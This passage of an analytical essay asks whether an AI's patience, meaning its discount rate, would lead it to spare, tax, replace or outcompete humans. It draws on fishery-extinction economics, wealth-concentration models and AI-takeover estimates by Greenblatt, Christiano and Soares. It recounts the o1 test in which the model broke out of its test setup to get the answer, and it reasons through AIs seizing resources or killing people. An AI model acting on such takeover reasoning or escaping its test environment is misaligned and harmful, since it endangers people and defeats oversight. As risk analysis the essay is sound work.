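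The AI's discount rate doesn't affect Yudkowsky's calculation. Leaving a gap in the collectors so that sunlight reaches people reduces the AI's income by the same fraction every year, so it reduces the present value of that income by the same fraction at any discount rate. But closing the gap requires building more collectors first. Suppose this takes 100 units of resources and brings in 1 unit a year, and the AI doesn't care about people. At a discount rate of 0.1%, the extra income is worth 1,000 units, so the AI closes the gap. At 5%, it is worth only 20 units, so the AI leaves the gap open and people keep their sunlight.

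Yudkowsky grants that looking after people would take few of an AI's resources if it wanted to do so. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, roughly five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Growing their food takes more, since crops capture little of the light that falls on them. He argues only that the size of the solar system would not protect people from an AI with no regard for them.

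This outcome also requires an AI that always wants more energy, since one content with a few gigawatts would leave the rest alone. Yudkowsky thinks companies will keep building more driven systems because these earn more money. He cites a 2024 security test of OpenAI's o1 model in which the program that o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model found an opening in the system running the test, started a new copy of the program, and had it print out the answer. This is good evidence that training on hard problems produces persistence within a task, but much weaker evidence that it produces a desire for ever more energy. Yudkowsky's point about competition is stronger, because a single AI with that desire could take the sunlight even if many others were content with less.

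### Whether people could keep well-paid work

The economist Noah Smith is more hopeful. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, on his blog Noahpinion, he supposes that an hour of a certain amount of computing power could produce $1,000 worth of medical work or $2,000 worth of electrical engineering. A human doctor produces $200 worth of medical work in an hour. The AI is five times as good a doctor, but using it as one means giving up $2,000 to get $1,000. The human keeps the job as long as there isn't enough computing power for both uses. Smith argues that cheaper computing wouldn't change this, because a richer society would find more valuable things to do with it.

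The doctor can live without computing power, but she and a data centre both need land and energy. Suppose the resources that support her for an hour could instead provide a fifth of the computing power in Smith's example. Used for engineering, that computing power would produce $400, twice what she does, so the resources' owner would make more by selling them to the data centre. Smith accepts that something like this happened to horses. Their feed became cheaper over time, but motor vehicles made better use of the urban land under stables and the human effort that went into caring for horses.

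So Smith's argument holds only if one of two things is true. The first is that something other than land and energy keeps computing scarce. He cites Rock's law, which holds that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. But a more expensive factory can produce much more computing power, and Epoch AI notes that the world's supply of computing power routinely doubles every few years. Epoch AI also suggests that in the short run AIs could multiply faster than the railways and factories they work with, which would push wages down before land ran short.

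Alternatively, governments could stop data centres from taking the land and energy that people need. Smith believes that most governments would do this if lives were at stake, and he now describes his essay as a case for some such limit. He also mentions that cash crops may have worsened a famine that killed millions of people in India in the late 1800s, so he knows that people have sometimes lost resources they needed to live because of markets. His solution may well work while people own the AI and governments can enforce the law, but no government could control Thompson's superintelligence, which has no rivals.

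The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok thinks horses are a poor comparison for people. Engines replaced horses almost perfectly, whereas he expects people and AIs to have different strengths. He also argues that people can use better technology, which horses could not, and that they will own the AIs and spend some of the profits on things other people make. He adds that workers have received 50–60% of output for at least 200 years despite repeated waves of automation, and that hundreds of millions of more capable competitors entered the labour market over the same period without impoverishing less skilled workers.

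This history is encouraging about machines that take over some tasks, but it is less relevant to machines that can do all of them. The abler competitors in it also had to eat, so they wouldn't work for less than it cost to feed a person, whereas an AI might. Tabarrok's point about technology assumes that people can afford the equipment, and his point about profits assumes that they own the AIs. Income from capital could support people who had lost their wages, but only if the AI respected their claims. Tabarrok accepts that nothing guarantees higher wages.

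A patient AI might have less reason to trade than an impatient one. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) models two parties who share a fixed amount of money and care only about their average benefit in the very long run. Suppose one party always spends everything on the other's goods. If the second party does the same, each holds half the money on average. If the second party instead makes everything for itself, it eventually holds all the money. The second party will therefore buy only if that at least doubles the benefit it gets from each dollar, whereas a party that cared only about today would buy for any improvement.

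The model is unusual because prices never adjust and a party that provides for itself keeps the money it spends. But it illustrates how two parties could stop trading even though both gain from each purchase. Cai and colleagues find that much weaker agents would get nothing from a superintelligence in equilibrium, because they wouldn't buy from it. People could manage without that trade if they kept their land and traded with one another.

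### When no amount of patience is enough

Thompson's condition can be applied to this problem, although he doesn't use it this way. In his model, an AI gets S in the year it plunders people and s in each later year, or T every year if it taxes them instead. It prefers to tax if its discount rate ρ is at most (T − s)/(S − T). For Thompson, s is what the AI can still get out of people after ruining them. Here, s is what machines would earn each year on the same land after replacing them. The values S = 100 and s = 1 are illustrative.

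| What people pay each year (T) | Highest discount rate at which the AI keeps them |
| --- | --- |
| 4 | 3.1% |
| 1.5 | 0.5% |
| 1.1 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | None |

As the amount people yield to the AI falls toward what machines would yield, the AI has to be more patient to keep them. If people yield 1.1 units a year, it needs a discount rate about as low as the one Stern used for climate change. If they yield 0.9, replacing them yields more in the first year and in every later year, so no discount rate could make the AI prefer to keep them. The same is true whenever s and S are both greater than T.

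Machines are also likely to improve. Suppose people yield an AI 4 units a year, and it can seize their wealth at any time for another 99 units. Machines on their land would yield 1 unit in the first year, growing by 10% a year for a few decades. An AI with a discount rate of 3% replaces people after 2 years, one at 1% after 12 years, and one at 0.1% after 15 years. An AI with no time preference would also replace them after 15 years, because machines would then yield about 4.2 units a year. In this example, more patient AIs keep people for up to 13 years longer, but still replace them.

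### When patience makes things worse

In these examples, the AI gains resources at first when it removes people. It might instead lose a lot of resources at first, because it might have to fight them, clear the land and build new machines, and their belongings might be of little use to it. Suppose the AI loses 10 units in the first year by removing people (S = −10). Keeping them would yield 1 unit a year, while replacing them would yield 2 units in every year after the first.

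| Discount rate | Present value of keeping people | Present value of replacing them | Better for the AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 1,001 | 1,990 | Replace |
| 5% | 21 | 30 | Replace |
| 9.1% | 12 | 12 | Equal |
| 20% | 6 | 0 | Keep |

In this case, replacing people is the investment. The AI gives up 11 units in the first year (10 to replace people and the 1 they would have yielded) and gains 1 extra unit in each later year, a return of about 9%. An AI with a discount rate below that replaces people, while a less patient one leaves them alone.

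Impatience doesn't protect people very reliably either, because the protection depends on how much it takes to remove them. If removing them took 1 unit instead of 10, the AI would give up 2 units in total to gain 1 a year, and any AI with a discount rate below 50% would replace them.

Whether an AI's patience helps people therefore depends partly on when it would gain or lose from removing them. Patience is a reason to keep them if the gains would come first and the losses later, and a reason to remove them if the order is reversed. A patient AI might prefer taxing a rich city to looting it, but still be willing to clear a poor village for solar panels that took decades to pay for themselves.

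### Clark's whales

An owner can also have a good financial reason to destroy an asset that would have paid an income forever. The mathematician Colin Clark showed in 1973 that a fishery's sole owner might profit from driving the stock to extinction. The economists Crutchfield and Zellner had concluded in 1962 that such an owner would never reduce the stock below the level that gives the largest sustainable catch, whatever the owner's discount rate. The journalist Jeremy Cherfas, who reported on the International Whaling Commission, had wondered why whalers were destroying their own livelihood until he read Clark and learned that money in the bank grew faster than the whale population.

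Munro and Sumaila (2015), in *On the Contributions of Colin Clark to Fisheries Economics*, explain the mathematics. If N is the number of whales, M the most that the sea can support and m the fastest rate at which the stock can grow, it grows by mN(1 − N/M) a year. In the simplest case, a whale costs the same to catch however few are left. The owner then keeps the stock at the level where one more whale would add to yearly growth at a rate equal to the discount rate:

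m(1 − 2N/M) = discount rate

If m is 5%, an owner with a discount rate of zero keeps the whale population at 50% of what the sea can support, which gives the largest sustainable catch. The owner keeps it at 40% if the discount rate is 1%, and at 20% if the rate is 3%. Above 5%, the equation has no solution with any whales left.

Clark's result requires that a whale sell for more than it costs to catch, even when the stock is almost gone, and that the discount rate be high enough. If the cost of catching a whale never changes, the rate must exceed m, the stock's maximum growth rate. If whales become more expensive to catch as they become rarer, the owner has another reason to keep some. Under Clark's more rigorous condition, which allows for this, a discount rate above 2m is enough to make extinction the most profitable choice if the last whales are still profitable to catch. For whales that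 can increase by at most 5% a year, that means a rate above 10%.

Economists disagree about how often it is profitable to fish a stock to extinction. Munro and Sumaila describe a 2007 article in *Science* in which Grafton and colleagues argued, from data on real fisheries, that owners would keep stocks above the level that gives the largest sustainable catch, even at high discount rates. Clark and colleagues replied that this depends on how the catch responds to fishing effort and the size of the stock. If the catch is proportional to E^α·N^β, where E is effort and N is the size of the stock, extinction is never profitable when α + β is above 1. When the sum is 1 or less, extinction is profitable at some combination of prices, costs and discount rates. Grafton and colleagues' estimates for one of the fisheries they studied summed to exactly 1, which is within the range where extinction can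 be profitable.

### The return elsewhere

These equations contain a discount rate, but even a very patient owner can profit from killing off their whales if they can invest the proceeds. Suppose a stock of whales would sell for 100 today or provide a catch worth 3 every year forever. If other investments pay 6%, the owner can kill and sell all the whales and get 6 a year forever. The owner's time preference affects how much of the money they spend, but a patient owner prefers 6 a year to 3 just as an impatient one does. *Aspects of Species Extinction* (Fisher 1987) therefore compares the growth of the species with the productivity of capital in the rest of the economy. If growth remains lower even as the stock shrinks, extinction can be the most profitable outcome.

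An AI that owned everything could still move resources from people to faster-growing uses, even though it couldn't put its money in someone else's bank. How long those uses keep growing matters a great deal. Suppose people produce 3 units a year for the AI, and it could turn everything they live on into 100 units of machinery. Other investments return 30% a year during a boom and 0.1% afterwards. The AI reinvests everything until the boom ends.

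| Length of the boom | Value at its end if the AI keeps people | Value at its end if it liquidates them at the start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 years | 3,128 | 1,379 |
| 20 years | 4,890 | 19,005 |

If the boom lasts 10 years, the AI does better by keeping people, because their payments will be very valuable once returns are low. If it lasts 20 years, the AI does much better by liquidating everything people have at the start. The break-even point is between 13 and 14 years. The AI is extremely patient, since it values a permanent income of 3 units at 3,000 once the boom is over, but it still liquidates people if growth continues for long enough.

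A boom has the opposite effect if removing people takes a lot of resources. An AI that can earn 30% elsewhere won't give up 11 units to gain 1 a year, a return of about 9%. It might reconsider removing people when its better investments ran out, and an AI with a low discount rate would still find 9% attractive.

### People who are costly to displace

A few whales might survive because they are hard to find. Sinn (1982), in *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction*, shows that if the cost of catching an animal rises without limit as the species becomes rarer, the most profitable policy always leaves some alive. This fits scattered fish better than fish that live in dense shoals, such as the Peruvian anchovy. Sinn adds that a species can still die out if too few survive to reproduce.

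In *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, Cropper (1988) finds that a low discount rate may not save a species whose stock is only just above the minimum it needs to survive. The stock would take so long to recover that its owner can make more by finishing it off, provided that the last animals are still worth catching. A large stock can be safe even when the owner's discount rate is higher than the species' maximum growth rate. By the same reasoning, people would be safest while they were still numerous and productive. If a disaster left them few and poor, an AI would have less reason to wait for them to recover, even if it was patient and their descendants would eventually have been very productive.

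Scattered people might also survive in places that would take an AI too many resources to clear. But an AI that wants the land wouldn't have to hunt down each person, just as a farmer who drains a marsh doesn't have to catch every frog in it. Fisher notes that most experts consider habitat loss a greater cause of extinction than hunting.

Fisher's analysis of habitat does give an owner one reason to delay destroying it. The destruction is irreversible, and nobody yet knows what the species there may be worth. Fisher mentions a wild relative of maize that grows back every year. If breeders could transfer this trait to crops, it could save farmers from ploughing and replanting. An owner who will learn more later should therefore be slower to destroy the habitat than one who only compares the average values of keeping and destroying it.

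Suppose people are worth 1 unit to an AI in the first period, while machines on their land would earn 2 units in each of two periods. By the second period, the AI will know whether people are worth 10 units (a 15% chance) or nothing. On average they will be worth only 1.5 units, so an AI that looked only at the average would replace them at once. But if it waits, it can keep them if they turn out to be valuable and install the machines if they don't, which gives it 3.2 units on average in the second period. Waiting loses it 1 unit now and gains it an average of 1.2 units later, which is worthwhile if its discount rate for the period is 20% or less. A patient AI would wait, but there is an 85% chance that it would then find people worthless and replace them.

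## Whether a patient AI would hold back for the sake of people

An AI that has concluded that people will never produce enough to justify the resources they use may still care a little whether they live. If so, it will spare them whenever it values their survival more than what it must give up to spare them. Much of what it gives up may be time. Building factories and power plants across the Earth as fast as possible could overheat the climate or take over the farmland, so an AI that wanted people to survive might have to build more slowly. The lower its discount rate, the less it would mind the delay.

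### The price of delay

Suppose an AI's projects will bring it one unit of value a year forever, but it delays starting them by a year. Every unit then arrives a year later, which multiplies the present value of the whole stream by the discount factor δ. At a discount rate of 5%, the AI loses 1/21 of that present value, or about 5%. The proportional loss is the same if the stream grows or shrinks over time, as long as the delay pushes all of it back by a year.

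An AI with a discount rate of zero would lose by waiting only the resources that became permanently unreachable in the meantime. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, some distant galaxies move too far away each year for anything leaving Earth to ever reach them, even at the speed of light. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that the reachable region loses about one part in 5 billion of its volume each year, or three galaxies out of some 20 billion. Waiting a million years would put about 0.02% of these galaxies out of reach, and waiting a billion years about 20%.

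An older estimate by Bostrom (2003) is consistent with this. *Astronomical Waste* estimates that every second of delay in settling our own supercluster of galaxies forgoes about 10^29 potential human lives, if computers simulate them. Bostrom still puts safety far ahead of speed. He says a one-percentage-point cut in the risk that civilisation never spreads would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, which implies a yearly loss of less than one part in a billion.

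The distant galaxies matter to an AI only if it can reach them. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, argue that it could do so surprisingly easily. In their plan, machines take Mercury apart in 31 years to build solar collectors around the Sun. The collectors then need at most six hours of the Sun's output to launch probes toward every galaxy within range. Probes launched at 99% of the speed of light could reach about 4 billion bright galaxies.

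These are the losses from a short delay, as a share of everything the AI values:

| Discount rate | Lost by waiting a month | Lost by waiting a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 1 part in 246 | 1 part in 21 |
| 1% | 1 part in 1,200 | 1 part in 101 |
| 0.1% | 1 part in 12,000 | 1 part in 1,001 |
| Zero | 1 part in 60 billion | 1 part in 5 billion |

If sparing people takes a month, the AI spares them when it values their survival at more than the share in the middle column. At a 5% discount rate, it would have to value their survival at about 1/246 of everything else it cares about put together. At a zero rate, one part in 60 billion would be enough.

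An AI that discounted at Stern's rate of 0.1% a year would be very patient by human standards, but a year's delay would be about 5 million times as bad for it as at a rate of zero. The lost galaxies would make up most of the harm only for an AI with a discount rate below about 0.00000002% a year. At 0.1%, an AI would hardly care about other galaxies, since anything 10,000 years away keeps only about 0.005% of its value and Andromeda is 2.5 million light years away. Nearly everything it valued would lie within a few thousand years of the present and a few thousand light years of the Sun, and people live at the center of that region.

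### How much regard would be enough

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that keeping people alive would probably slow an AI's industrial growth by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He estimates that the AI would give up well under a billionth of the resources that AIs could eventually reach. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, guesses in a comment on Nate Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?* that the delay would be closer to a month than a year, and that killing people would gain an AI between a trillionth and a billionth more resources. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and Christiano points out that people spend far more than that on things they care about only slightly, such as the proper treatment of fictional characters.

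These fractions describe what an AI that doesn't discount would lose. An AI that discounts would lose more, and Greenblatt says that slight regard might not save people if a month's delay lost the AI much more than one part in a million, which corresponds to a discount rate of about 0.0012% a year. Even Stern's rate is higher than that. Greenblatt also considers an AI with much greater regard for people, enough to give up more than a thousandth of its resources for them. A thousandth is far more than the AI would lose from a month's delay at 0.1% a year and slightly more than it would lose at 1%, but much less than it would lose at 5%.

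An impatient AI may be less dangerous in other ways. As Greenblatt notes, it has less reason to seize power if much of what it would gain has lost its value to it by the time it succeeds, and it has more reason to accept a deal with people now.

Because sparing people seems to require so few resources, some writers on AI risk expect them to survive in permanent disempowerment, living well but never controlling more than a sliver of the world's resources. They reason that a superintelligence would already know how to cure diseases and run a pleasant society, so once it had set aside some matter and energy for people, it would save almost nothing by making their lives worse. It would also lack the motive farmers have for keeping hens in cages, since people would produce nothing it wanted. This argument depends on the AI caring at least slightly about people, perhaps because it learned from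 human writing. Similarly, humans would probably save a civilisation of intelligent octopuses if doing so were safe and took almost no resources.

One objection is that a superintelligence with a discount rate above zero might put finishing its own projects quickly ahead of people's survival, for instance by turning the living world into computing hardware. This is a good objection, because the AI would lose next to nothing by holding back only in the cases near the bottom row of the table.

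The AI could use fewer resources by sparing less. Greenblatt mentions that it might destroy the natural world but keep people in a shelter, or scan their brains and run the copies on computers, which might take a trillionth of its resources. It could use even less by letting everyone die and recreating humanity later from genetic records and archives. This would suit a very patient AI that cared about humanity but not about the particular people alive, since a gap of a thousand years is insignificant in a future of billions of years. An AI that discounted at 5% a year would place practically no value on a humanity restored in a thousand years, so if it cared about humanity at all, it would have to preserve the people who already existed.

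Even an AI with a discount rate of zero might care too little about people to hold back, because a billionth of all the stars it could use is still an enormous number. A reader replying to Greenblatt imagines an AI that loses 1 unit of value for each person it kills and gains 1,000 for each star it uses. This AI would value all eight billion people only as much as eight million stars. By Ord's reckoning, delay loses thousands of stars every second, so the AI would wait only an hour or so, although the reader thinks it would slow down to avoid killing people. To wait a month, it would have to value each person about as much as a few stars.

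A very patient AI may worry much more about the danger from people than about the delay they cause. Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, and that killing them would be easier than watching them forever. At a discount rate of zero, a one-in-a-million chance of losing everything to such a rival is as bad as 5,000 years of delay. Christiano replies that even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of serious trouble from people to much less than one in a billion, using much less than a trillionth of its resources. That seems plausible for an AI that is already in full control, but less so for one that is still fighting for it.

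### Whether it would care at all

People protect some species they have no use for, and AIs might do the same for people. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this comparison in *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect an AI to end up with strange desires, and they see the wish to preserve nature as an accident of human psychology that an AI would be unlikely to share.

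They add that the wish wouldn't help people much even if an AI shared it. Humans campaign for pandas while the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog die out unnoticed. Many would happily alter the botfly, whose larvae eat their way out of living animals, so that it caused less pain. An AI with similar feelings about people might breed humans who had no loneliness or no music.

Soares thinks that getting an AI to care about people even slightly, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as getting it to share human values in full. Christiano disagrees, because he thinks preferences form in messy ways and there are many ways a mind might come to care slightly about the civilisation that made it. He accepts that the AI might not care, but thinks nobody can be 90% sure that it won't. Greenblatt puts the chance of at least slight regard at about 85%, counting cases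 in which someone else, such as an alien civilisation, gives the AI something in return for keeping people alive. The reader who gave the example about stars puts the chance at 10–15% at most.

None of these numbers rests on much evidence. Christiano's point seems enough to rule out near-certainty that an AI would be indifferent to people. But as Yudkowsky and Soares's botfly example illustrates, an AI that cares slightly about something to do with people may not care about keeping them as they are. Greenblatt's overall guess is that if AIs with the wrong goals took power, about half of all people would die, with a 25% chance that everyone would.

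### When AIs compete

The estimates of a billionth or less apply to AIs as a group. An AI that slows down while its rivals don't can lose far more. Suppose two AIs each control half of all industry, and each doubles in size every month until no resources are left. If one pauses for a month to move people to safety, the other becomes twice as large, and the first ends up with a third of everything instead of half. It loses a third of the resources it would have had, compared with one part in 60 billion if it had no rival. Being patient doesn't reduce this loss, because the AI never gets those resources back.

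Christiano thinks this kind of conflict is the most likely reason humanity would die out after an AI takeover. Soares doesn't expect long struggles over resources because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive lead.

Competition could also erode AIs' regard for people. AIs will build other AIs, and those that hold back for people will have fewer resources to put into successors. If their holdings grew by 1% less than other AIs' in each generation, the ratio of their holdings to the others' would fall by more than 99% over 500 generations. Slight regard for people would survive only if AIs agreed to stop competing before many generations had passed.

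One reply is that a patient AI, which cares very little about when its values are realized, can behave exactly like its most ruthless rivals, secure as many resources as possible, and act on its values only when the competition is over. Selection then doesn't favor indifferent AIs over caring ones, because both behave the same way while they compete.

To keep its share, an AI that cares about people has to do everything its rivals do, including taking the farmland if that is the fastest way to grow. People may not survive this competition, even if the AI still cares about them afterward. Their fate would depend on whether it could bring them back, or whether it cared about them enough to accept a smaller share.

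Expansion into space may involve less of this competition than it seems to. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that probes could fly directly to distant galaxies instead of hopping from star to star. The furthest colonies would then be at most two steps from the original civilisation, leaving few generations in which values could drift. But the danger to people comes earlier, while AIs are still building up industry on Earth.

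### Leaving resources for later

A patient AI might also hold back for its own reasons, if resources became more useful with time. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, suggest that nobody has seen any aliens because old civilisations may be aestivating, the summer equivalent of hibernating, until the universe gets colder and their resources become more useful.

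The idea rests on a physical limit on computing. Erasing one bit takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of whatever absorbs the waste heat, so at half the temperature the same energy can erase twice as many bits. Some computations avoid erasing anything, but correcting errors always requires it. Empty space is now about 3 degrees above absolute zero and will cool for roughly another 1.4 trillion years, to a minimum temperature some 10^30 times lower. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that converting the Earth's mass to energy then would power more computation than converting the whole observable universe would now.

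The floor matters because without it a perfectly patient civilisation might wait forever. Even with it, the usual rule is that the civilisation should wait only if its discount rate is below the growth rate it gets from waiting. A gain of 10^30 over 1.4 trillion years is a growth rate of about one part in 20 billion a year, and Stern's discount rate is 20 million times too high. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that a civilisation that can switch itself off might discount by the time it experiences rather than by calendar time, in which case the trillion years would pass in an instant for it.

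But their civilisation expands before it sleeps, to get as much raw material as it can, and posts machines to guard what it has taken. The machines would stop newcomers from doing anything that reduces the territory's value, such as sending out their own colonising probes.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that there is no reason to sleep. They say it is a mistake to assume that waste heat must go into empty space. Suppose a civilisation has a hot rock and a cold rock. An engine running between them can power the erasure of bits and put the waste heat into the cold rock until both rocks reach the same temperature. The number of bits it can erase depends on the rocks, not on how cold the sky is, so the civilisation gains nothing by waiting.

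The civilisation uses up negentropy, a measure of how far a system is from the even state in which everything has the same temperature. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of error, whenever it is used. Bennett and colleagues conclude that waiting helps only after a civilisation has taken control of all the matter it can reach and run it down to that even state. Even inert matter is useful, because a civilisation could build containers from it, trap some of the cold radiation that fills space, and treat each container as a fresh cold rock. The falling temperature of the universe is therefore an extra reason to take control of as much matter as possible. They caution that a more realistic model of the expanding universe might overturn both sides' conclusions.

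Robin Hanson, one of the three, adds in *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active* on Overcoming Bias that computers use less negentropy per step if they run slowly. A patient civilisation might therefore do everything slowly, but it should start as soon as it can. It would also have to stay alert enough to notice an attack.

A patient agent would have another reason to act early, because starlight that escapes into space is lost to it forever. Bostrom likewise complains of suns that light and heat empty rooms. How much this loss matters depends on technology. According to Sandberg and colleagues, a typical star turns only about 0.07% of its mass into light over its whole life. That is a trivial loss to a civilisation that can convert the remaining mass into energy. A civilisation that has to rely on fusion, as stars do, would be losing its main fuel, and would want to collect the light or put the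 star out.

### Saving is not sharing

An AI that leaves a coalfield untouched for a million years has left it to people only if it lets them dig there. Both sides in the argument over aestivation expect a patient agent to take control of resources early, but they disagree about how soon it would start using them.

People could still benefit from a patient AI that owned the resources they use. If the AI did not plan to start collecting sunlight for another billion years, the light would otherwise go to waste, so the AI would lose nothing by letting people grow crops with it. But every tonne of fuel that people burned would reduce the AI's store. People would therefore do best under a patient AI if they lived on things it could not save. Sunlight would no longer be one of those things if the AI could store it or stop the Sun from giving it off, because the AI would then give up energy it could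 have saved whenever people grew crops.

A patient AI that cared about people might even deny resources to those alive now for the sake of people in the future. If a unit of energy could support many more lives in the distant future than it can today, an AI that counted all lives equally, whenever they occurred, would want to save the energy. It would feed the people alive now only if it cared about them in particular, or if the amount they needed was too small to be worth saving.

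## An economy in which the most patient savers own nearly everything

A patient AI might come to own most of the world's wealth without taking anything from anyone. If the law protects everyone's property and AIs can own wealth or manage it for people, an owner who spends slightly less than the others each year and invests the difference will gradually own a larger share of the total. In the simplest models, this continues until the most patient owner has all the capital, meaning the machines, buildings and equipment used in production.

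### Ramsey's conjecture and Becker's proof

Ramsey (1928) derived the rule that links patience to the rate of return in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*. At the end of the paper, he conjectured that a society in which some people are more patient than others would divide into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level".

Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, proved a version of this result for households that live forever, foresee all future wages and returns, and cannot borrow. Every household earns a wage. Each new machine adds less to output than the one before, because the number of workers is fixed.

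Suppose one household has a discount rate of 1% and the others 3%. At first capital returns 5%, so they all save, and the return falls as machines accumulate. Once it drops below 3%, the others prefer to spend their savings, but the patient household keeps buying machines until the return reaches 1%. It then owns all the capital, and the others live on their wages. Even a small difference in patience is enough in the long run, so if another household had a discount rate of 0.9%, it would have ended up with all the capital instead.

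Becker proved that the economy could stay at rest only in this state, but not that it would ever reach it. Economists who divided time into separate periods later found cases in which the economy never came to rest, including one in which the most patient household repeatedly ran out of capital. Mitra and Sorger (2013), in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, treat time as continuous, as Ramsey did, and prove that the most patient household always owns everything after some finite time.

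The ban on borrowing protects the impatient households. Mitra and Sorger mention a 1982 proof by Bewley that without it, everyone except the most patient eventually consumes nothing. Suppose a worker earns 1 unit a year, discounts the future at 5% a year and can borrow at 0.1%. At that interest rate, all her future wages are worth about 1,000 units today. With η = 1 (so that being twice as rich halves the value of one more unit), she spends nearly 50 units in the first year and about 5% less in each later year. After about 80 years she is living on less than her wage because the rest goes to her creditors, and a century after that she keeps less than 1% of her wage. People usually can't leave their debts to their children, but governments can leave theirs to future taxpayers.

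### Patience and accurate beliefs

A patient investor can still lose money by misjudging the future. *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (Sandroni, 2000) shows that among investors with the same discount factor, those who predict accurately end up richest and the rest drop out of the market. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) also lets discount factors differ, and finds that an investor's survival depends only on discount factors and beliefs.

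Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, combine the two in a survival index:

ln δ − Σ p·ln(p/q)

Here δ is the investor's discount factor, p is the true probability of each event and q is the probability the investor gives it. The second term is zero if the investor's beliefs are correct and grows as those beliefs become less accurate. An investor whose index is below the highest in the market eventually consumes almost nothing.

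Suppose investors bet every year on a fair coin. A person who discounts at 5% and knows the coin is fair has an index of −0.049. An AI that discounts at 0.1% but thinks the coin lands heads 65% of the time has a slightly higher index, −0.048, so it ends up with the person's wealth despite its large error. If the AI thought the chance of heads was 66%, the person would end up with the AI's wealth instead.

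These results require that investors can trade claims on every possible event. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) explains how accurate investors can lose out when some of these claims can't be traded. If over-optimistic investors push up the price of an asset, accurate investors may see little reason to buy it and consume more instead. Because they save less, their share of wealth then falls.

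The results also assume that the economy's total resources don't grow too fast, but in an economy run by AIs they might well do so. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (Yan, 2008) allows for growth and finds that survival also depends on risk aversion, which in these models is the same number as η. By the Ramsey rule, a saver's consumption grows at (r − ρ)/η a year. If the return r is 10%, the consumption of an AI with ρ = 0.1% and η = 2 grows by just under 5% a year, while that of a person with ρ = 3% and η = 1 grows by 7%. The person gets ahead despite being less patient, because the value of extra consumption falls more quickly for the AI.

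### What patient owners do to wages

As long as machines need workers, it is good for workers if the owners of capital are patient. Patient owners build more machines, and Mitra and Sorger's model has wages rising with the stock of capital. Suppose output is Y = K^(1/3)·L^(2/3), where K is capital and L is labour, so that workers always earn two thirds of output. If 5% of machines wear out each year and the owners do no work themselves, the economy settles at these levels:

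| Owners' discount rate | Capital per worker | Wage | Workers' share of all consumption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 100 | 100 | 80% |
| 1% | 215 | 129 | 92% |
| 0.1% | 275 | 140 | 99% |

The most patient owners have the most capital but account for only 1% of consumption, because the return is so low that nearly all the income from their machines goes into replacing worn-out ones. If AIs owned every machine but still needed people to run them, people could live very well.

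Taxing the owners could make these workers poorer. In Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht explains that savers who require a certain return after tax will build fewer machines until the return before tax is high enough, and that having fewer machines lowers wages. Suppose the government in the example above takes half of the return left after wear and tear. If the owners discount at 5%, wages fall by 18%, and workers would be worse off even if they received all the revenue. If the owners discount at 0.1%, wages fall by only 1%, but the tax raises less than 1% of output.

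### When machines no longer need workers

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that because the rich save more and earn higher returns, inequality tends to grow indefinitely unless something like a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts it. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) argues that he was probably wrong about the past but right about the future.

Trammell and Patel argue that in the past, capital accumulation corrected itself. A third hammer is not much use to someone with two hands. Each new machine therefore made workers more valuable and other machines less valuable, which raised wages and lowered returns. They compare the owners of capital to people who own the oases in a desert. An owner who digs another oasis earns more, but if all the owners keep digging until the desert is a swamp, water becomes so cheap that they earn less than before, and the benefit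 goes to the people who buy the water.

The evidence for this account of the past is fairly strong. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. This account would also explain why capital's share of income in rich countries stayed between about 20% and 40% for so long.

Under full automation, machines could do everything that workers do, so they would remain useful however many there were, and the return to owning them would no longer have to fall. In Becker's economy, the patient household stops accumulating wealth when the return has fallen to its discount rate. If the return never falls that far, people who save more than others keep getting richer relative to them.

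Inequality would be extreme even if everyone saved at the same rate. The Gini coefficient, a measure of income inequality, is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has all of it. Trammell and Patel suggest it might settle at around 0.95 if everyone also earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and suffered no shocks. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. Today's poor would be in a weak position because 42% of Americans own no shares, and the poorer half of Americans have about half their wealth in housing, which doesn't help produce robots or computers.

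If people saved at different rates, nearly everything would eventually belong to those who started out rich, saved the most, kept to their plans and took the right amount of risk. Suppose an investor can bet each year, at even odds, that a coin will land heads, and it does so 60% of the time. Staking a fifth of their wealth each year makes it grow fastest in the long run, by about 2% a year. Staking half shrinks their wealth by about 3% a year, and staking everything loses all of it the first time the coin lands tails. A family that lost its fortune could never earn it back, because work would no longer pay enough.

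Albrecht replies that labour's share of income would fall to zero only if machines could replace people perfectly in every task or capital kept growing forever, so easier substitution is not enough. Capital keeps growing only if each additional machine, however many already exist, earns more than the return savers require plus the value the machine loses. If a machine loses 30% of its value each year to wear and obsolescence and savers require 3%, it must earn more than 33%. If the return falls below that, accumulation stops. Capital might by then receive 70% or 80% of income, but workers would still get the rest.

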